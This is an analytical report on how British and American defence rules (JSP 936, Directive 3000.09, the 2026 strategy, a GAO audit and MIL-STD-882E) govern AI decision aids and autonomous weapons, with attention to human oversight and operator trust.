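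Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. The senior responsible owner, the official in charge of the project, must tell the Army's RAISO if the detector is "medium or high risk". These two terms do not match the five-step scale. The RAISO must ensure that suitable assurance is in place. If the ethical risk is significant, the project should also have an ethics manager and some form of independent ethics assurance.

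Engineers must then analyse the hazards that the AI introduces and report any new ones to the people responsible for the wider system's safety. They must also define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the detector is meant to work, such as daylight and particular altitudes and dust levels. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. This is often impossible with machine learning, so they must instead show that the training algorithm and the data together meet the requirement's intent.

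The *safety case*, the argument and evidence that the whole system is acceptably safe, must also cover the AI's particular risks. The directive does not specify who signs the safety case, leaving that to the ministry's existing safety rules.

Testing must cover the operational design domain, including its edges and realistic unusual cases, and must show that the detector behaves safely outside it. An independent team uses the verification data to check the model. Once the detector is in service, staff must monitor its performance and the conditions around it. If it behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. For important or risky decisions, an expert should also check the output.

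The owner of each risk judges whether the evidence is adequate. The ministry allows some wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. Where AI replaces human decision-making, a project may also be able to argue that the AI adds no more risk than the people did. This makes it possible to approve useful but imperfect software. It also means taking the external view again. If analysts working alone had classified 940 clips correctly in clear weather, both teams in the earlier example would pass with 950, including the one whose analyst never checked anything.

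| Step | Who approves or accepts |
|---|---|
| Legal advice | Legal advisers advise, but the directive names no signatory |
| Minor or moderate ethical risk | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |
| Major ethical risk | A defence-wide body, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Severe or critical ethical risk | The ministry's second permanent secretary, or a minister in exceptional cases |
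| Safety case | No signatory named; existing safety rules apply |
| Test and assurance evidence | The risk owner judges whether it is adequate |
| Transfer from developers to users | The receiving organisation's RAISO accepts the risk of use |
| Annual statement of ethical assurance | The organisation's executive board submits it to the second permanent secretary |

The directive requires the receiving RAISO to understand and accept the risk of using the product. But *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's progress report on these officers, describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". They do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for the assurance of any particular one. Most risks stay with local managers, who escalate the serious ones. If the detector later misidentifies a bus, responsibility could be disputed,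 because the RAISO accepted the risk but others judged the evidence.

### Difficulties in practice

By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had nominated a RAISO, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described implementation as at a "formative stage". Across the RAISOs' statements, the biggest problem was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Some RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs, and the ministry recognised that this would not be enough as the use of AI grew. The need for money had been clear from the start. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), "Responsible AI is not free", and budgets have to allow for training, skills and technical assurance.

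The progress report is upbeat overall and concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because it comes from statements by the officers responsible for that governance. The report also gives no figures for how many projects received each risk rating, or how many the ministry refused or halted. Its admissions are more persuasive, since the ministry had little reason to exaggerate them. One is that turning the policy into usable guidance for particular systems "remains an ongoing task".

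Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reached a similar conclusion in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026). They reviewed the directive's requirements and grouped the practical difficulties into eight areas, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written summary. The areas include adequacy of evidence and argument, management of evidence, interaction between people and AI, and ethics. They consider the directive a sound foundation for governance but think it still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. They studied the text of the rules, so their work can identify where a project is likely to struggle but not how often projects fail.

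The directive requires confidence "commensurate with" the reliance people place on a system, but the ministry declined to provide a scale for judging whether evidence is adequate. One project might test the detector with two analysts on 50 dusty clips and another with 20 analysts on 5,000, and both could claim to comply. A fixed number would suit some systems badly, but without any benchmark, a risk owner who lacks technical support has little basis for rejecting the smaller test.

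The Defence AI Centre, part of the ministry, has since published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which helps the companies that build these systems. Whittaker describes it in *AI and Defence*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon. Suppliers do not need a RAISO of their own. The handbook has templates for *model cards*, short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits, and for *system cards*, which do the same for the whole system in its setting. It also sets out what evidence each stage needs and who should escalate a problem to whom. System cards are more useful for a human-AI team, because a model card can record the detector's accuracy without any mention of the analyst. The handbook's part on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

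Contracts are another weak point. RAISOs reported a pressing need for more consistent terms, and suppliers vary in what they can deliver. CSIS notes that a model that tested well can fail six months into operational use, as conditions shift or an enemy adapts. The directive requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but contracts do not yet put this in concrete terms. If the Army has not paid for continued access to the detector's data, it may struggle to tell why accuracy has dropped.

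The rule on labelling AI products may also be hard to enforce. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, cites a freedom of information request in reporting that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The request concerned office work, and the directive exempts common office tools if the risk from their output is low. It does not show that targeting reports go unlabelled. But without a central record of where its staff use AI, the ministry would have trouble checking whether they follow the rule.

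### Does it matter what the system does?

In its cover note, the ministry says that compliance depends on how an AI system does something, not on what it does. It therefore publishes no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It reasons that developers can carry out almost any idea well or badly. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it much more likely that staff can modify a system, or the arrangements around it, to give people meaningful control.

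The claim fits the vehicle detector well. One version might hide its uncertainty and flood the analyst with boxes, while another might show her when conditions are poor and slow down. Both find vehicles, so putting "vehicle detection" on an approved list would approve the bad version too.

The directive's approach works less well when people object to what a system is for. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop software for Asgard, a programme meant to help British forces find and strike targets faster. Critics in the article warn that using AI to speed up targeting decisions will inevitably kill more civilians. "Inevitably" seems too strong, because a commander could spend the time saved on extra checks. But if the forces use that time to strike more targets, the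 critics have a point, and better screens and logs would not address it. Slowing the process down might, but it would sacrifice the speed that the ministry is paying for.

A weapon that selects and attacks people without anyone's approval is an even harder case. A low error rate will not reassure someone who thinks a machine should never make that choice. The ministry would respond by modifying the weapon until people have meaningful control. If that means adding a person who approves each target, the weapon no longer performs the disputed function, which shows that the function mattered. If it means that people set the area, time and type of target beforehand, the weapon still performs that function and the objection still applies. The cover note's claim does not settle this dispute, which depends on what involvement is "context-appropriate".

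In practice, the ministry also gives some weight to what AI is used for. It gives special attention to AI used in attacks, and Computer Weekly quotes its position that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon".

### The 2026 reports on AI choosing targets

That position may be shifting. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". *СМИ рассказали, в какой стране могут разрешить ИИ выбирать цели на войне*, from the Russian state outlet Вести.ru, attributes a similar remark to Al Carns, a defence minister, who reportedly said that people should be involved but that it should always be possible to remove them from the process in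 exceptional circumstances. Both outlets were retelling the same newspaper story, so they do not confirm each other, and the Russian version deserves particular caution.

No published change of policy followed in June. On 10 June, the defence secretary and senior officials sent all defence staff a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). They called for much faster adoption of AI, including swarms of uncrewed systems, and promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework. They did not mention letting AI select targets.

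Such a change might not require a new version of JSP 936. The directive requires meaningful human control through context-appropriate involvement, but it does not explicitly require a person to choose every target. Officials could decide that in some contexts, such as a swarm under heavy jamming, setting limits beforehand is enough involvement. That would considerably reduce the analyst's authority over the system without changing the directive's wording.

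Britain's government has since changed, and the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed military AI partnerships with Ukraine in August and the United States in September. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) urges his government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency. JSP 936 already requires testing for the ministry's own projects. But the ministry wrote that rule, can tailor it for a project that cannot comply, and publishes too little for outsiders to see how often it does so.

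## American rules on military AI and the 2026 audit

The Pentagon has no single counterpart to JSP 936. It issued ethical principles for AI in 2020, tenets of responsible AI in 2021, an implementation plan in 2022 and a revised directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. Only the directive is a binding order, and it applies only to weapon systems. In 2026 the administration ordered a rewrite of the directive and redefined "responsible AI". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also found that year that much of the 2022 plan was unfinished.

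### Principles, tenets and a plan

The Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the U.S. Department of Defense reprints them in Directive 3000.09. Under the *responsible* principle, personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. *Equitable* means taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. *Traceable* means that the relevant people understand the technology and can audit its methods and data. A *reliable* system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life. A *governable* system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it does something it wasn't meant to do.

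These principles have the same gap as the British ones. The equitable principle concerns bias in the AI, so a project could satisfy it even if its analysts accept every box the drone-video detector draws.

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed the principles and added six tenets to guide their use. According to KJZZ, the tenets mainly stress department-wide oversight, verification, "real-time monitoring" and cooperation with allies. The GAO's Alissa Czyz distinguished them from a department instruction because they came in a memo.

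The 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, turned the tenets into 64 "lines of effort", or tasks for particular offices. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) provides guidance and policy, while the armed services and defense agencies, which the department calls components, carry out the tasks and staff and fund them. One of the first tasks they finished was to name a responsible AI lead in each component.

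After four years, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). This count weights all tasks equally, although naming a lead is much easier than building a tool for testing AI.

According to the plan, responsible AI would speed up adoption by building trust, which overcomes people's hesitancy about using AI. But calibrated trust also requires people to stay hesitant when the AI is less reliable. An analyst who relies on the detector as much in a dust storm as on a clear day trusts it too much.

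| Year | Document | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Five ethical principles | A statement of aims, which the 2023 directive makes compulsory for AI in weapons |
| 2021 | Six responsible AI tenets | Guidance in a memo |
| 2022 | Implementation plan with 64 tasks | Assigns tasks to offices; AI in weapons must be consistent with it |
| 2023 | Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the whole department, but only for weapon systems |

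The directive gives the principles and the 2022 plan some force by requiring AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. No such order covers AI tools that are not part of a weapon.

Two copies of the same software can fall on opposite sides of this boundary. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that uses autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators". If the vehicle detector is part of an armed drone, the directive probably applies. If it runs on video from an unarmed drone and another aircraft makes the attack, the directive may not apply, although the analyst does the same job and the people on the road face the same danger. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. That would cover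 both cases, but it would also apply rules written for munitions to many databases and planning tools.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase, but it does impose duties connected with it.

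Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also need approval, so a drone like the Altius must go through review even if operators usually approve each attack.

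At the first review, officials check the design and the plans for testing. At the second, they must verify that the weapon's interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. A credible demonstration would have to observe operators using the weapon. In this respect the American rule is stronger than JSP 936, which has no such express requirement.

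Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. One exemption covers purely semi-autonomous weapons. Another covers supervised weapons that defend manned bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they are intended for use against materiel, such as incoming missiles, and not people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify. The two aircraft it hit in 2003 had people in them, but the exemption depends on the intended target, and Patriot's crews thought they were firing at missiles. A supervised weapon must also be designed so that operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but a poorly trained crew with only a few seconds to act may be unable to do so.

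In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons. The requirements on testing, training and interfaces still apply under both the waiver and the exemptions.

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, or else break off or ask for more instructions. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, confirm that any AI meets its design requirements for robustness, and check that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After a change to the weapon, they must check that its critical safety features still work.

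The detailed section on testing covers hardware, software and the system's behaviour but does not mention operators. A service could test a weapon thoroughly under this section without showing its crew a false target to see whether anyone objects. A realistic trial might reveal how the crew would react, but the Army's trials of Patriot before 2003 never tested this reaction.

The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgement. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Unlike the British provision on calibrated trust, this is compulsory, and it might have helped the Patriot crews. But it is easier to certify that an operator took a course than to show that she can question a symbol on a screen when she has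 a minute to decide.

*Interfaces.* Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and see which actions they need to take and which the weapon will take by itself. The weapon must also give clear feedback on its status and have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shoot-down is right, this rule directly addresses the tactical director's mistake about the launchers. It would have helped less in the Tornado shoot-down, where the Patriot crew could see what the system was doing but had no good way to tell that the missile symbol was wrong.

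### What the phrase leaves open

The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no such approval. Appropriate judgement might therefore mean choosing a truck on a screen, or deciding in the morning that a swarm may attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley until noon. The directive also sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

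A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive's text does not support this, at least in the usual military sense of the phrase. The official may have meant that people decide when and where to use a weapon, which is a much weaker assurance.

The directive also sets no figure for acceptable risk. Under it, the services are to minimise failures, which means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A single figure would make little sense for both a ship's gun and a swarm of drones, but without one, reviewers have to decide case by case what is good enough.

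Changes to the human side of a team may not require a new senior review. An approved weapon needs one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. These triggers do not include the number of operators, their experience or the time they have. If the Army approved a weapon with one operator for every four drones and later gave each operator 20, the equipment and mission could stay the same while each operator's chance of catching a mistake fell sharply. The directive does require monitoring for changes in "use", and commanders must employ weapons consistently with their design and training. Those rules might catch the change, but they rely on the people who made it to notice that it matters.

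Advocates and experts praised the 2023 revision, telling Breaking Defense that it clarified the review process, with a flowchart and a new working group to advise on it, and imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, but partly for that reason called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems.

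DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon does not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot see which weapons officials refused or what they accepted as a demonstration of human judgement, which makes it hard to judge how strict the reviews are.

### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum to its senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). The strategy calls for an "AI-first" fighting force, sets new deadlines for developing AI, and tells the department to measure what new AI tools contribute to its missions.

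The strategy changes what "responsible AI" means. In the earlier documents, the term covered judgement, bias, traceability, testing and the ability to switch a system off. According to the GAO, the strategy describes responsible AI as the use of models free from "usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications, and makes a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it. Defense One (2026) quotes the section's title, which replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The section forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The strategy also requires the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI service contracts.

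Objectivity could be a useful test of a model, because commanders make worse decisions when a planning tool gives them slanted answers. But a commander could know that a model is objective and free of a supplier's restrictions without knowing how the detector performs in dust or whether her analyst has time to check it. The new definition covers the model and its contract, and largely drops the people who work with the model. The strategy did not repeal the 2020 principles, and Directive 3000.09 still requires AI in weapons to comply with them.

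A second change may matter more in practice. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Because the directive is a departmental order, the board's power, read literally, would extend to the directive's rules on testing and training, which the directive's own waiver does not cover. It is unclear whether the board could or would waive those rules. It cannot waive the law of armed conflict.

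### The April targeting doctrine

In April the military approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon has not released the unclassified document, so the public account relies on Bloomberg's reading of it. According to Bloomberg's report, republished by NDTV, the doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor.

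The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, which carries the same report, adds that the passage comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon.

The same document warns several times against relying on AI too much. It advises caution with AI output that lacks human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war, whatever tool they use. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them.

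A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that the revision came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. This makes it less likely that the chapter was simply a reaction to the January strategy. The spokesperson also said a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm was a key update. This material came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but Bloomberg could not tell whether the document reflected lessons from the Iran war.

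On 25 June, the day Bloomberg's report appeared, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to help commanders plan and choose targets. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". The network would give commanders options but would not select or strike targets by itself. On this description it is a decision aid and may well fall outside Directive 3000.09. The commander's judgement is still formally central, but software compiles the list she chooses from. An outside observer would see a human decision each time, even if the commander always took the first option.

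### The June memorandum and the missing directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026 and notes that it gives the directive a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The memorandum says fairly little about what the new directive should contain. It says the directive should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and should follow the memorandum's general policy that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum accuses America's competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight, but does not specify how much oversight American weapons need.

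The memorandum's section on accountability is narrower than its title suggests. It makes commanders and agency heads answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. It does not mention civilians killed in an attack. The laws of war still protect them, but the section gives officials writing the new directive no guidance on who should answer for a mistaken strike. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for paying only "lip service" even to the constitutional rights it names.

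Other parts could help human-AI teams. Within 120 days, officials were to produce a curriculum teaching national security staff what current AI systems can and cannot do. They were also to submit standard methods for testing AI, which would make it harder for one project to pass after being tested on 50 clips while another is tested on 5,000.

The new directive was due by 3 September 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued it. The DefenseScoop article *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November on a new headquarters for drones and robots, due to begin work by October 2027. The article does not mention a new autonomy directive, but that alone proves little because the memo dealt with another subject. The Pentagon may have finished the directive without announcing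 it, since it also kept its targeting doctrine unpublished. The January 2023 version remains the latest public one, and suppliers and allies have nothing newer to follow.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause relates to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to impose such a limit.

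Anthropic's position raises a technical question and a policy question, which call for different answers. The technical question is whether a model is reliable enough for a task, and the company that built it has useful evidence about that. The policy question is who should make the final decision to use force, and officials can reasonably object to a private company settling it through a contract. A blanket "any lawful use" clause is a problem because it removes both technical and policy limits. Contracts should still take account of a supplier's technical warnings, such as that a detector fails in snow, even if they override its moral objections.

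The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position without naming Anthropic. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they may grant waivers of up to a year.

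In late June, The Straits Times still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks, with tools in use for operations in Iran. It reported no settlement of the dispute. The dispute's current status is uncertain, and the other facts may also have changed since June.

### What the GAO found

The GAO's October review, which a Senate committee requested in 2024, looked at how the department was carrying out its responsible AI policy. The auditors examined the 2022 plan, interviewed officials and surveyed ten projects, including tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance data and help with tactical decisions. The ten projects made up less than 3 per cent of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026.

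Accounts differ slightly on who answered the survey. KJZZ describes ten officials who worked on ten projects, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes ten components, each answering about one selected project. Both accounts could be correct if one official replied for each component.

Most respondents said they had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets, but their other answers were less reassuring. The last column of the table, which does not come from the GAO, shows how wide the uncertainty would be, at 95 per cent confidence, if the ten projects were a random sample.

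| Answer | Number out of 10 | Share of all projects compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26–88% |
| Requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 | 12–74% |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 | 7–65% |

The GAO selected the ten projects itself, so even these wide ranges probably understate the uncertainty. At least four of the projects departed from the tenets five years after the Pentagon adopted them, although the policy is supposed to cover everything. These results are not enough to conclude that 40 per cent of all the Pentagon's AI projects do the same.

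Identifying a risk is good practice, and the six teams that reported one may have looked harder than the other four. Some projects were at an early stage, as Czyz pointed out, so their requirements may still change. "Don't know" could mean that nobody had planned any monitoring, or that a colleague had planned it without telling the respondent. Either would be a concern, because someone who helped build the tool should know who will monitor it once soldiers rely on it. The respondents had a reason to sound compliant because they were describing their own projects, so their unfavourable answers are more believable than their favourable ones.

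None of the reported survey answers covers what operators do. A project could have requirements that match the tenets and a plan for continuous monitoring without ever counting how often its analysts overrule the software. The GAO was auditing the department's management of AI, so this omission is not a flaw in its work, but a better score on the same survey would not show that the teams had become safer.

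The staffing figures are more reliable because they are complete counts. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help the whole department, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The office responsible for careful use of AI now answers to an official whose main task is to deliver technology quickly. This need not weaken the office, but it has less direct access to the department's leadership if care and speed conflict.

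The Responsible AI Working Council, where components share information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told the GAO that they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. Six of the ten components surveyed said that sharing tools and good practice would help them apply the tenets. ExecutiveGov mentions inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as one of the problems during the gap. This inconsistency also affects the survey, since two officials who told the GAO that their requirements were "aligned" may have meant different things.

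The GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both, but a GAO representative confirmed to NPR on 22 October, only eight days after publication, that the department had done neither. The GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, including one to define each organisation's responsibilities for AI work. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, had similarly complained in 2025 that the department has plenty of people in charge but too little clarity about their responsibilities.

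### Are speed and lawful use enough?

The department's first argument is that delay is dangerous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave entirely as intended. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Soldiers die if an adversary's drones arrive while officials are still reviewing the defences against them.

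A memo on defences against drones shows how the department applies this. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force.

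Much of this is sensible. Nobody gains when two services repeat the same safety review of the same system, and the memo also states that delivering equipment counts as success only if trained people can use it lawfully and safely. But officials must explain every refusal in writing, and perhaps not every approval, which gives them an incentive to approve. Reusing another service's test results is also riskier for a human-AI team than for a machine alone. A jammer may work equally well for the Army and the Marines, but a trial with experienced operators is weak evidence of how new recruits will use it.

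The department also argues that existing law limits what soldiers may do, so AI needs few limits of its own. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is hard to dispute as a statement about blame, and it avoids the responsibility gap that appears when everyone blames the machine.

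It is a weaker argument for treating lawful use as enough. An operator can use a tool lawfully only if she knows roughly when to trust its output. That knowledge comes from testing, training and monitoring, which the understaffed division is supposed to support. A rule that holds the operator responsible without ensuring she has that knowledge could lead to more cases like that of the Patriot tactical director, whom an Army board wanted to reprimand.

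Critics of the department also deny that it must choose between speed and care. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". In his view, good testing shows that a system works and teaches its operators where it fails. Soldiers also need to recognise when they should not leave a decision to a machine. The GAO similarly links better staffing to faster adoption. Neither Daniels nor the GAO gives figures for how much time a responsible AI review adds to a project or saves later, and the department has published none on the delays it complains about. On the available evidence, there is a good case for quicker reviews but not for doing without them. A division with three people seems at least as likely to cause delay as one with ten.

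Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote on 21 September that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, fears that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months and has to take account of what adversaries can do. His point supports reviewing the directive every year, as the June memorandum requires, whether its rules are permissive or strict.

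Congress could make some of the rules harder to waive. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it, would write parts of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, is not especially worried about the coming update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to legislate the human role in decisions about force. The Senate bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but like the directive, it does not define those levels.

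## The system safety standard applied to an AI adviser

Directive 3000.09 has no method for rating the risk of an unintended attack. Engineers take one from MIL-STD-882, the American military standard for system safety. The edition in force is 882E, issued in 2012 and amended in September 2023. *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in GlobalSpec's catalogue of engineering standards, lists it as the most current.

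The standard can apply to any Defense Department system, including a tool that recommends targets and falls outside Directive 3000.09. Suppliers must follow it only if their contract requires it. Within the department, a separate instruction requires each project's lead systems engineer to use the standard's method, according to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, a presentation by two officials in the department's engineering office (DeLuca and Vega, 2024).

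### From hazard to accepted risk

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of 882E, defines a *hazard* as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. If software marks a civilian bus as a troop carrier, the wrong mark is a hazard, and a resulting attack that kills the passengers is a mishap.

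Engineers rate each hazard by *severity* and *probability*. The four severity categories are catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. Any hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic, so a hazard that could kill the only person in a car gets the same severity rating as one that could kill 40 bus passengers. The table shows how probability determines the risk level for a catastrophic hazard. Its numerical ranges are examples from an optional appendix.

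| Probability | Example range | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium |
| Eliminated | The hazard no longer exists | None |

The risk level depends heavily on what the engineers divide the number of mishaps by. Patriot's two friendly-fire shoot-downs in 2003 count as a remote mishap and a serious risk when divided by coalition sorties, but as a frequent mishap and a high risk when divided by Patriot's own engagements. The appendix allows several denominators, including missile firings and flight hours. A project must document its choice, but an official who sees only the word "serious" would not know that another denominator gives "high".

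Engineers should reduce a risk by changing the design if they can. If they cannot, they should add protective devices, then warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. A project whose only safeguard is an instruction to "check every target carefully" goes against this advice.

An authority must formally accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Under the standard, the Pentagon's acquisition instructions determine who that authority is. For serious and high risks, a user representative at an equivalent level must also agree. If field experience shows that a risk is higher than expected, the authority must accept it again.

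Civilians near a target have no representative in this process, although engineers must consider harm to the public. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the 2023 change added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for projects to identify any requirements for reducing it. The Pentagon's action plan had called for features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch. Hales lists no change to the software tables.

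### How much control the software has

Engineers can rarely estimate how often a particular software function will fail, so for software they combine severity with a *software control category*, which ranks the software by how much control it has and whether a person or another safeguard can intervene.

| Category | What the software does | What can prevent a mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment | No planned intervention is possible |
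| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, or displays information that requires immediate action | Independent safeguards with time to act, or a set action by the operator |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards for each hazard |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions | Avoiding a mishap does not require the operator to act |
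| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | Not applicable |

Category and severity together give the *software criticality index*, in which 1 is the most demanding level.

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
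| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

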